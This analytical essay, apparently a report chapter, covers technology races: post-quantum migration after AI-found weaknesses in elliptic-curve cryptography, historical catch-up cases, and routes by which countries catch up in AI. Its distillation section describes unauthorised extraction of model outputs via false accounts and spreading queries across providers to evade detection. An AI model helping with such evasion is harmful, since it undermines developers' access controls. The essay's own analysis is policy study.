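Suppose secrets must last 20 years, migration to new codes takes five and the old codes are broken in ten. A message sent at the end of year 5, just before the migration finishes, should stay secret until year 25, but an adversary who recorded it can read it from year 10. Its exposure of 20 + 5 − 10 = 15 years is the worst case. A message sent today would be exposed for ten years.

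Migrating in one year would reduce the longest exposure only from 15 years to 11. The larger benefit is that fewer secrets would be exposed, because an adversary could record vulnerable messages for only one more year instead of five, though nothing done now can protect messages already recorded.

The time needed to break each key limits how much of this material an adversary could read. Modern web connections use a fresh key for each session. At Londe's estimated speeds, one machine working all year could break about 8,760 elliptic-curve keys or 116 RSA-2048 keys, a tiny fraction of the sessions on the internet, so its owner would have to choose targets carefully. Older systems often used the same RSA key for years, so breaking one key could let an adversary read every session recorded in that time. A mathematical attack that needed little computing power would not have the same limit, since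 its owner could run it on many computers.

Like old messages, some property can't be protected by switching to stronger codes. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million dormant bitcoins are vulnerable. Many are dormant because their owners have lost the private keys. Nobody can move those coins to safer addresses, so the first person able to break the keys could take them.

### The weaknesses found in 2026

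In early December 2026, governments and AI companies disclosed that AI had helped find new weaknesses in codes already in use. The announcements were confusing, partly because on 30 November Anthropic had published an unrelated method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic said the method was not a practical attack, and outside cryptographers agreed.

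On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, saying that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some systems in use. The NSA and two other federal bodies also said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged everyone to migrate as soon as possible. According to Ma (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk.

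Britain had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre calling the discovery "new" and "valid". Whitehouse would not say which codes it affected or whether it involved quantum computers. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use it. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reported that the prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA.

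*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how American officials, Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated their messages to calm people after a week of conflicting warnings. On 5 December, the two companies confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the mathematics itself but did not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose.

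The two companies named no codes and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They restricted access to the findings and strengthened safeguards meant to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also moved their own migration, which had been several years away, up to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish sooner.

The affected code may be P-256, an elliptic curve used across much of the internet. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred an attack on 256-bit curves from the NSA's choice of which algorithms to flag, and that Bruce Schneier, a security expert, heard from a source he trusted that P-256 was "broken".

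Cryptographers call a code broken when an attack needs fewer steps than the code is supposed to require. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve should take about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 would be 268 million times faster, but a computer taking a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. Outsiders who don't know how many steps an attack takes can't tell whether it lets anyone read messages now.

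### How long a code-breaking lead might last

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarises a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic made its discovery in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. If so, only Anthropic had the discovery for roughly a month. The word "reproduced" does not make clear whether OpenAI had a hint of what to look for, and the companies say only that they made their findings separately.

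The similarity between two American companies' models is also weak evidence about the gap between countries. The best public Chinese models were about four to nine months behind the American ones in 2026. If the same lag applied here, a Chinese lab could find the weakness between February and July 2027. It might take longer if the American companies' unreleased models are further ahead than their public ones, or less time because everyone learned from the American warnings that there was something to find.

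Google's work on elliptic curves is a better-documented case. In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues withheld the design of their quantum attack and published a mathematical proof that they had one. Withholding the details gained Google about three months. An independent team published a design with similar resource requirements for the main step in June, Żarski and colleagues report, and by late July participants in an open contest had improved a reference design for that step by more than half on the contest's measure.

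Secret leads used to last longer. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented what became RSA, four years before researchers in the United States published it. Few people outside intelligence agencies worked on such problems then. Several companies can now set large numbers of AI agents to work on them, so a lead seems more likely to last months than years. An agency might still have found the same weakness long ago and kept it secret, and Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information know whether the NSA had.

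### Using a weakness or fixing it

A government that discovers a weakness can exploit it secretly or warn people to change their codes. The United States uses the same public codes as much of the world, so secrecy leaves its own companies and agencies exposed if a rival makes the same discovery.

Suppose a rival will find the weakness in nine months and moving critical systems to a new code will take 12. If the government warns people immediately, those systems will be exposed for three months. If it exploits the weakness for six months before warning them, the systems will be exposed for nine. Secrecy is therefore more attractive to a government that expects a long lead or relies less on the code than its rivals do.

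The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose security flaws or keep them secret. Soghoian argues that it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. In 2014 Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, for at least two years and had exploited it. The NSA denied this.

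In December 2026 the government warned of the danger without revealing the method. Defenders could start work, but a rival still had to find the attack for itself. The NSA could still use the weakness against anyone slow to migrate, although no public evidence shows that it has.

The secrecy also had drawbacks. Soghoian writes that the experts who know the details have apparently had to promise silence, so everyone else has to rely on hints. He worries that rushing to replace software around the world could break important systems. Delay would be worse than rushing for anyone holding long-lived secrets, but an organization with few of them can reasonably wait for its suppliers' tested updates.

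### The case for being first

In his staff paper, Federici argues that whoever first builds a code-breaking quantum computer "could lock in irreversible strategic superiority". The winner could threaten nearly all encrypted data, including government secrets and financial records. He also expects the winner's lead to last, because a rival can't build a quantum computer just by refining existing technology and would have to solve many new problems. The Commission has urged Congress to treat quantum technology as essential to national security, though it did not necessarily endorse everything in the paper.

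The argument that the first country gains an advantage is strongest for recorded messages, which it could spend years reading because its rivals could no longer protect them. The argument is weaker for new messages, because rivals can protect these without building a quantum computer themselves, as long as they change their codes before someone else finishes one.

Many governments and companies have started moving to post-quantum encryption. An executive order in 2026 moved the deadline for American federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and new equipment for national security systems must use post-quantum methods from 1 January 2027. Google aims to finish by 2029. Britain wants its most important systems to migrate by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse said about 70 per cent of its internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. If a code-breaking quantum computer appeared in 2032 and these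 governments had met their deadlines, it could read far fewer valuable messages than one that appeared today.

Żarski and colleagues found that systems can already switch to new ways of agreeing on encryption keys with little overhead, but that digital signatures are harder to replace. Small devices may lack the memory or bandwidth for larger signatures, and owners may be unable to update equipment already in the field. A country that moved its messages to new encryption but left old signatures in its power stations could still be vulnerable to forged software.

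The benefit of early migration also depends on whether the new codes are sound. The failures of SIKE and HAWK, and Anthropic's November result, are reasons to doubt that any one of them will last. The usual answer is to design systems so that their owners can replace a code quickly, and to keep alternatives based on different mathematics. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on related mathematical problems, but the United States has also approved a signature method that doesn't rely on those problems and has chosen a backup for ML-KEM.

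China has invested heavily in another defence, quantum key distribution, which sends keys as particles of light and reveals attempts to intercept them. By August 2025 its network was more than 10,000 kilometres long and reached 80 cities. But keys are exposed at relay stations, and the method doesn't provide digital signatures, so China needs post-quantum codes too.

The evidence supports spending on quantum research and on migration to new encryption standards, but it doesn't support calling the winner's overall position irreversible. The loss of old secrets would be permanent and could be grave for particular people or weapons programmes. But the winner would gain fewer new secrets as targets migrated, and a rival could later build its own machine. For a smaller country with no prospect of finishing first, migration is far cheaper than joining the race, since the new standards are public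 and many of its citizens will receive them through ordinary software updates.

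## Comparing earlier races and how the losers fared

Some countries that fell behind in technology caught up within a few years, and others took more than a century. Four cases cover most of that range. The important facts in each are how large the lead was, how long it lasted, what the leader did with it, and what closed the gap or kept it open.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | How long the lead lasted |
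|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States | Soviet Union | Four years as a monopoly, nearly 30 in number of weapons |
| Computers | United States | Soviet Union | Until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 |
| Memory chips | Japan | United States | About 15 years, until South Korea overtook Japan |
| Industrial machinery | Britain | China | More than a century |

### The American atomic monopoly

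The United States had the only atomic bombs in the world until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. For most of that time, the United States had very few. The US Department of Energy gives a count for each year, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher counts. The Soviet figures come from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

| Year | American bombs (DOE) | American bombs (Gartner) | Soviet bombs |
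|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

In September 1945, American military planners calculated that they would need at least 123 bombs to destroy the main Soviet cities. By either count, the arsenal passed that number only in 1949, the year the monopoly ended. Trained teams also had to assemble the bombs, and in 1948 the air force had only about 30 aircraft that could carry them.

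Few people knew how small the U.S. nuclear arsenal was. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bombs under civilian control. He complained that the public could not tell whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The government did not release official figures for these years until 1993.

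Some Americans wanted to use the country's atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it got far. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of the bomb. In August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the US navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war to secure peace. President Harry Truman's government disowned the speech.

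Truman had practical reasons to hold back as well as moral ones. In May 1949 a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

American officials also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949 the CIA judged that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that what leaders believe about a rival's progress matters as much as the real state of the technology. The CIA's mistake probably helped keep the peace by making a preventive war seem less urgent. If a government overestimated its rival's progress, such a war might seem more urgent.

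The United States got little from its atomic monopoly. In 1946 it proposed putting all atomic weapons under an international authority, but the talks stalled over inspection. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that summer the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, though the planes could not carry atomic bombs. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade the following May, after an airlift had kept the city supplied.

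The Soviet Union used both espionage and its own industry to end the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

The Soviet Union had a blueprint for an atomic bomb, but it had hardly begun to mine the uranium it needed. It seized stocks in Germany, opened mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, and used prisoners to build its plants. Its first large plutonium reactor started up in 1948.

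Spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, which may have mattered a great deal. Without spying, it might not have tested its first bomb until 1950 or 1951. By 1951 the United States had about 440 to 640 bombs, several times the planners' minimum. The American monopoly might have lasted long enough to become useful, though it's far from certain that Truman would have used it.

The United States kept its lead in numbers of nuclear weapons long after its monopoly ended. CNDP lists 3,057 American weapons and 200 Soviet ones in 1955, a ratio of 15 to 1, and 31,982 against 6,129 in 1965. The United States could not safely disarm the Soviet Union at either date, so even a very large numerical advantage did not give it control over its rival.

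### Soviet computers

In 1964 the American company IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers that differed in speed but ran the same programs. Customers could move to a bigger model without rewriting their software. Soviet factories were making more than a dozen types of computer, and most could not run each other's programs. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, IBM's announcement showed Soviet engineers that a compatible family was practical.

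The Soviet Union was also far behind in quantity. Mstislav Keldysh, president of its Academy of Sciences, reported that the United States made 22 times as many computers, with 65 times the total capacity. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025), in *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*, found his figures and the government's secret response, a decree of 30 December 1967, in Russian archives.

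Soviet planners decided to build their own family of compatible computers, called Ryad ("row"), by copying IBM's System/360. It's unclear when they chose IBM's design. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, noted that the official history dated the decision to December 1969, but that a senior Soviet scientist had leaked it at least five years earlier. Five Eastern European countries joined the project in 1969.

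Copying IBM's machines would save the Soviet Union the cost of designing a new system and let it run the many programs already written for them. But by the early 1970s, the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* described the project as "in serious trouble" and at least three years behind schedule.

The first Ryad machines, the Soviet bloc's copies of IBM's System/360, went into production in about 1972, seven years after IBM delivered the first System/360. By then IBM was selling the next generation, the System/370, and the Soviet Union set out to copy that too. A country that copies a computer always starts late, because it has to wait for the original, obtain one, work out how it was made and build a factory. If computers double in power every two years, a seven-year lag leaves the follower's machines with about an eleventh of the power of the leader's. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of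 Computers* (1978) judged the Ryad family backward by Western and Japanese standards, though still important to the Soviet economy.

Many Russian historians and engineers have blamed the 1967 decree for ending original Soviet computer design. The historian Anne Fitzpatrick called it the "Make-or-Take" decision, according to Cappiello's University of Maryland thesis. Bodrova and colleagues read the full text and found that it ordered the country both to make its own computers and to buy foreign licences. The government planned to build 24,300 computers between 1968 and 1975, put up 40 new plants and rebuild 56 others. Bodrova and colleagues still think that copying IBM gradually squeezed out Soviet designs.

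The plan failed early. In June 1969 a Communist Party official reported that funding was only about a third of what the government had promised. Builders had finished 90,000 square metres of factory space in 1968 instead of the planned 126,000. Ryad's main research centre lacked equipment and mathematicians, and nobody was making some of the parts it needed.

Explanations of the lag emphasise central planning, missing suppliers or Western export controls. The archives best support the first two. Western controls can't explain why Soviet builders left factories unfinished, or why the decree had to order better paper for punched cards. Bodrova and colleagues blame poor planning and weak links between scientists and factories, and between civilian and military industry.

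Western export controls probably made things worse for the Soviet Union, especially in chip-making equipment, which it had trouble producing itself. Western governments coordinated the controls through a committee called CoCom, but they allowed some sales. Time magazine reported that in 1975 the airline Aeroflot bought two American computers, for about $5 million each, to handle reservations on international flights.

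Aeroflot, the world's largest airline, still had no computerised booking for its domestic flights. The Soviet State Bank had no modern computer system for accounting, and shops didn't use computers to track their stock. The Soviet Union was therefore further behind in using computers than in making them, and better copies of IBM's machines would have solved only part of the problem.

The Soviet Union never recovered from this loss, and neither has Russia. Of the four, this is the clearest example of a gap that outlasted every attempt to close it. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept its security, because its nuclear weapons continued to deter an attack. Weak computing probably slowed its economy, but the country had so many other economic and political problems that nobody can say how much computing contributed to its collapse.

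### Japan, the United States and memory chips

Memory chips hold the data a computer is working on. American companies invented the main type, called DRAM, and had about 70 per cent of the world market in 1978. By 1986 they had about 20 per cent, and Japanese companies had about three-quarters. The Japanese chips had fewer defects, and the large firms that made them could keep investing through years of losses. Intel, which had sold some of the first DRAM chips, left the business in 1985.

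Many Americans expected the loss to spread. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that the policy establishment feared Japan would use its dominance in electronics and semiconductors to become the world's leading economic power.

In 1986 Japan signed an agreement with the United States, promising to stop its companies from selling chips below cost. In a side letter, Japan accepted that foreign firms expected to gain 20 per cent of its market within five years. In 1987 the United States decided that Japan was not complying and put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. The foreign share reached 20 per cent at the end of 1992.

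The agreement did little to bring American companies back to DRAM. It raised prices, which hurt American computer makers and increased the profits of Japanese chipmakers. It also helped South Korea compete. Samsung was investing heavily there, and by 1993 it was the largest DRAM maker in the world.

The United States recovered by selling products other than DRAM, a type of memory chip. Intel concentrated on microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, and the personal computer made them far more valuable than memory. American firms also led in software and in designing chips for other companies to manufacture. The United States passed Japan in total chip sales in 1993 without regaining its old share of the DRAM market. It could make this shift because it still had the engineers, customers and universities that new products needed.

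Japan then lost its own lead. Its last large DRAM maker, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012, and the American company Micron bought it. 凤凰网's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026) reports that Japan's share of the whole semiconductor market fell from about 50 per cent in the 1980s to less than 10 per cent.

Japan's government is now funding a return to advanced chipmaking through Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that is working with IBM to make 2-nanometre chips, which are among the most advanced in production. By June 2026 public support had reached 2.6 trillion yen, according to TechNews 科技新報's *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). Rapidus made its first prototype in July 2025, though Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025) reported that the company would not say how many of the chips worked.

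Rapidus's harder problem is finding customers. According to Asia Times, Taiwan's TSMC has about 70 per cent of the market for making other companies' chips, and second-placed Samsung has 7 per cent. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Rapidus was talking to more than 60 companies but that none had committed to a large order. One executive told Reuters that his company could not move all its orders to Rapidus because TSMC might not take it back if Rapidus failed. Better technology alone would not overcome this kind of lock-in.

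The schedule has also slipped. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Nikkei report that the company's more powerful chips for AI data centres will not reach full production until fiscal 2028 or later. Rapidus still plans to start making standard chips for products such as cars and robots between October 2027 and March 2028. TSMC began producing 2-nanometre chips in volume in late 2025, so Rapidus would be more than two years behind in the AI chips that customers want most.

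One Japanese official told Reuters that it would take ten years to know whether Rapidus had succeeded. Even if Rapidus fails, Japan will remain a rich country that supplies materials and equipment to chipmakers everywhere. Japan lost an industry and much potential income, but it kept its security and independence.

### Britain, China and the Great Divergence

Before the Industrial Revolution, most economies grew slowly and at similar rates. From the late eighteenth century, Britain and then other industrial countries grew faster than the rest. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz called this the "Great Divergence" in a 2000 book of that name.

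The economist Angus Maddison produced the best-known estimates of Britain's share of world output, though his early figures are rough. He put it at about 3 per cent in 1700 and 9 per cent in 1870, a threefold rise. Tom Davidson cites an eightfold rise in his argument about outgrowing the world, but that would need an earlier starting date or a different measure.

China's share of world output fell from about 33 per cent in 1820 to 9 per cent in 1913 and about 5 per cent in the mid-twentieth century. Its total output was slightly larger in 1913 than in 1820, so most of the fall came from growth elsewhere. But its population had grown faster than its output, so the average person was a little poorer.

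Britain used its advantage in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, when its steam-powered gunboats could move up Chinese rivers against wind and current. The treaties that followed gave Britain Hong Kong, opened Chinese ports to its merchants and took away China's right to set its own tariffs and to try British subjects in its own courts. China remained a state, but it lost part of its sovereignty for about a century. It had nothing like a nuclear deterrent to make such a war too dangerous for Britain.

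Britain also tried to stop its technology from spreading. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Neither measure worked well. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run a cotton mill in England, sailed to the United States in 1789 and helped build one there the next year. Germany and the United States industrialised during the nineteenth century, and Japan became a major power within about 40 years of starting its reforms in 1868.

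China could obtain much of the same technology. From the 1860s its government built modern arsenals and shipyards, but it changed little else, and in 1895 it lost a war to Japan. Rebellions, foreign invasion, civil war and later Communist planning all held back its economy. Historians disagree about how much each mattered, and about how far Britain's early industrialization depended on cheap coal and colonies. But Japan faced the same industrial powers and caught up, so Britain's head start can't fully explain China's long delay.

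China's recovery began in earnest with its market reforms of 1978. From 1990 to 2019 its economy grew by about 9.5 per cent a year. It now produces about a fifth of the world's output after adjusting for prices. It has therefore regained much of its former share, but only after five or six generations had lived with the loss.

In January 2026 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI could cause a second divergence. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, compares countries by AI investment, model performance and how widely they use AI. The United States came first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. American companies received $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies about $9 billion, although the Chinese government also spends heavily on AI.

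Some of the report's other evidence weighs against a divergence. Only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, but Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, trailed the United States by just 11 months. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024 and low-income countries for less than 1 per cent, partly because many of their people lack electricity. The poorest countries therefore seem to have more reason than China to fear being left behind.

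The report does not fully answer its own question. It collects estimates of how much AI might add to output over ten years, ranging from about 1 per cent to 45 per cent. If the United States gained the full 45 per cent and China gained nothing, China's economy would go from about 65 per cent of the size of America's to about 45 per cent, at market exchange rates. This would be a serious loss for China, but a good decade of growth could reverse it.

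The economists leave out AI that could do everything people do, saying it would lead to a very different world. They cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that growth could then reach 45 per cent a year. Their report also promotes the administration's own AI policy, so its ranking of the United States is more trustworthy where other researchers have found the same thing, as they have for compute.

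### Does it matter who invents first?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that being first to develop a technology matters less than most people think. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which people can keep improving and use in almost every industry. Ding thinks a country rises by spreading such a technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. In the usual theory, it rises by dominating a few new industries, such as cotton in the 1780s or chips in the 1980s.

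*From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) summarises his evidence from three industrial revolutions. In Britain, productivity began to climb only decades after the famous spinning machines appeared, as factories and mechanical skills spread. Between 1870 and 1914, Germany had the best chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools and interchangeable parts throughout manufacturing. In the 1980s, Japan excelled at making computer hardware, but American firms used computers more, especially in services.

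Ding explains these differences mostly by training. Britain's mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures to workers, and American universities created computer science degrees early and enrolled large numbers of students. He calls this "skill infrastructure", meaning the education that gives ordinary firms enough engineers to use a new technology. He also tests the idea on more countries, using data on software training and the spread of computers.

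The Soviet case fits his theory well. The Soviet Union had excellent mathematicians and could build a working copy of an IBM computer, yet its shops and banks hardly used computers. Japan's experience with memory chips fits too, since dominating the market for one product did not make Japan the leading economy.

Several scholars challenged Ding's theory in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Drezner objects that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that elected leaders have little reason to act on its effects if those take decades. Ding answers that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many fields mention a technology in their patents. This helps with the first objection but not much with the second.

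Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that Ding infers good institutions from good results. If a country's training system counts as effective because the technology spread, no case could disprove the theory. They also call for more attention to other countries' power to block access, which matters for AI because one country can cut off another's supply of chips.

David Kang's explanation is simpler. He thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States because it had too few people. He says Japan would have needed three times America's output per person to match its economy. The real figure is about twice, because the American population in the 1990s was roughly double Japan's, but his argument still holds. China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of America's output per person to match its economy.

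Ding replies that Japan came close. In the early 1990s its total output reached 71 per cent of America's and its output per person about 85 per cent, whereas China's total output is now only about 65 per cent of America's. But the two figures for Japan are inconsistent, because a country with half of America's population and 85 per cent of its output per person would have an economy about 42 per cent as large. The 71 per cent reflects the high value of the yen at the time. Adjusted for prices, Japan's total output never came close to America's, and China's is already larger. Kang therefore has the stronger argument here, and Japan is weaker evidence for Ding's theory than it first appears.

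In a 2025 interview with ECIPE, a European research institute, Ding said that his book tries to explain only part of Britain's rise. It examines how technology raised productivity, supposing that technology was the main cause. The book is therefore of little help in judging whether a country could use a short lead in AI to win a war.

The theory suggests that a country whose models are a few months behind has not lost much economically if it can train enough people to use them. Ding thought in 2024 that the United States was better placed than China to do this, and he warned American leaders not to undermine that advantage by turning away Chinese students. China has since made spreading AI through its industries a priority, so his forecast now looks less secure than his general argument.

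### How much slower technologies can show about AI

The atomic monopoly ended before the United States had enough bombs to exploit it. The United States took about four years to build the arsenal its planners considered the minimum, and the Soviet Union took about four years to catch up. If AI made both processes ten times faster, the result would be the same. The danger to a follower comes from a change that speeds up the leader more than the follower.

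Physical bottlenecks could keep a follower behind. In the 1940s, a shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet bomb project more than a lack of ideas did, and advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for China today. A leader that already has its chips can make rapid progress in software while the follower is still building factories. But a spy who steals the files of a finished AI model gets a working product, whereas Klaus Fuchs could give the Soviets only a description of the bomb.

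AI is also spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Much of the American productivity growth of the 1990s came from computers that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the share of American firms using AI to produce goods and services rose from under 4 per cent in 2023 to about 10 per cent in September 2025. If AI keeps spreading this quickly, a follower may have years instead of decades to respond, but it can also adopt the technology sooner.

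None of the four technologies did the research that improved it. Steam engines helped supply their own fuel by pumping water out of coal mines, but they could not design better engines. Computers came closest, since engineers used them to design new chips, and computing is also the field in which the Soviet Union never caught up. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it can replace workers and help to spread itself. The earlier races can't settle that question, and they are weaker evidence for anyone who expects AI to take over most research.

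The more extreme forecasts require a lead in growth far beyond past experience. Between 1700 and 1870, Britain's economy grew about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than the world's. In Sytsma's simulations for RAND, a leader needs a margin of about 26 points to reach a 100-fold gap in 20 years. No country has ever sustained such a margin for that long, which is a good reason to doubt that one will but doesn't prove it impossible.

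The sample also leaves out many losers. The Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and China were all large countries that survived long enough to compete again. Hawaii was an independent kingdom until 1893, when American residents overthrew its queen with the help of US marines, and the United States annexed it five years later. Because it is no longer a country, it doesn't appear in lists of countries that fell behind and recovered. These cases are therefore less reassuring for small states than for large ones.

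Even without this bias, four cases could not establish much. If the true chance of a permanent loss were 20 per cent, all four followers would still recover completely about 41 per cent of the time. If it were 50 per cent, they would do so about 6 per cent of the time. The real record is more mixed than four complete recoveries, and China counts as a recovery only if a recovery can take 150 years.

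## Finding the ways back for a country that has fallen behind

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The next month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues report in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese commentators asked why a country with a five-year-old national AI plan had not made the breakthrough itself. Chow reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more, but by early 2025 it had shrunk to months.

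China narrowed the gap with far less compute than the United States. The table lists the main ways a follower can catch up.

| Route | What the follower needs | What the leader could do |
|---|---|---|
| Published research and reverse engineering | Skilled researchers and products to examine | Publish less and restrict sales |
| Open-weight models | Chips to run and adapt them | Stop releasing weights |
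| Distillation | Access to a stronger model's answers | Hide the model's reasoning and check customers |
| Theft of weights or designs | Spies or hackers, and the means to use what they take | Improve security |
| Recruitment | Money, and experts willing to move | Pay more and welcome immigrants |
| Cheaper methods | Good engineers | Adopt the same methods |
| Domestic chipmaking | Tools, factories and years of funding | Block sales of tools and parts |
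| Wider use of second-best AI | Trained workers and willing firms | Spread its own AI faster |

### Copying ideas and using open models

DeepSeek's 2025 models showed how quickly ideas can spread. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 but kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek had trained the model on problems whose answers a computer could check, rewarding it for correct ones. During training, the model's reasoning grew longer and its answers improved. DeepSeek published both the method and the weights, the numerical settings that make up the finished model.

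DeepSeek also used cheaper methods. The model underlying R1 has 671 billion of these settings but uses only 37 billion for each fragment of text. DeepSeek estimated that its final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Investors wondered whether AI companies would need as many chips as expected, and American technology shares lost $1 trillion in value, according to Gul. By the end of 2025, though, DeepSeek had fallen more than seven months behind the frontier.

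A more efficient training method helps a follower less if the leader can use it too. If a published technique halves the compute needed to train a model, a leader with seven times the follower's compute can still train seven times as many models. The follower gains ground only if it keeps the technique secret or if extra compute brings the leader little benefit.

A country that has fallen behind can use open-weight models instead of paying to train its own from scratch. A leader can stop publishing new ones, but it can't withdraw the copies people already have. Chinese companies now publish many of the best open-weight models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on the Arena text leaderboard and cost 40 per cent less. A small country can run such a model, but it needs chips and depends on someone else to publish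 the next version.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains several forms of distillation. A developer can ask a stronger model for worked examples or for the reasoning behind an answer, use it to remove errors from training data, or have it grade answers. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether someone has correctly translated a large piece of software into another programming language.

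Companies often distil their own models to make smaller ones. In *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown*, Fudan University objects that the United States is treating a widely accepted technique as theft. The American complaint is that Chinese companies distilled models without permission, allegedly using false accounts to get around access restrictions.

Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Nathan Lambert, an outside researcher, estimated that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Even a third of that would be about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that DeepSeek reportedly used to train R1. That is a lot of training material, though CNAS overstates the difference when it says a third would exceed R1's total "by orders of magnitude".

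The amount of text doesn't show how much the models improved. CNAS argues that these companies would hardly have put so much effort into something that didn't work. But it concedes that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Better evidence came when American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If this is right, distillation was saving Z.ai time, but one delayed model can't show how much of China's progress depended on distillation.

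The leader can hide its models' reasoning, verify customers' identities and block accounts that send suspicious patterns of questions. CNAS points out that each company sees only the traffic on its own systems, and that cloud providers promise to keep customers' data private. A follower can therefore make its pattern of questions harder to spot by spreading them across several providers. But it needs new access for each generation of models, and it is unlikely to surpass a model just by copying its answers.

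### Stealing files and hiring people

A country that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and the model may be out of date within months. Stolen chip designs are less useful to a country whose factories can't make the chips. The security company Recorded Future (2025) expected China to keep using economic espionage and foreign recruitment alongside legal means of catching up.

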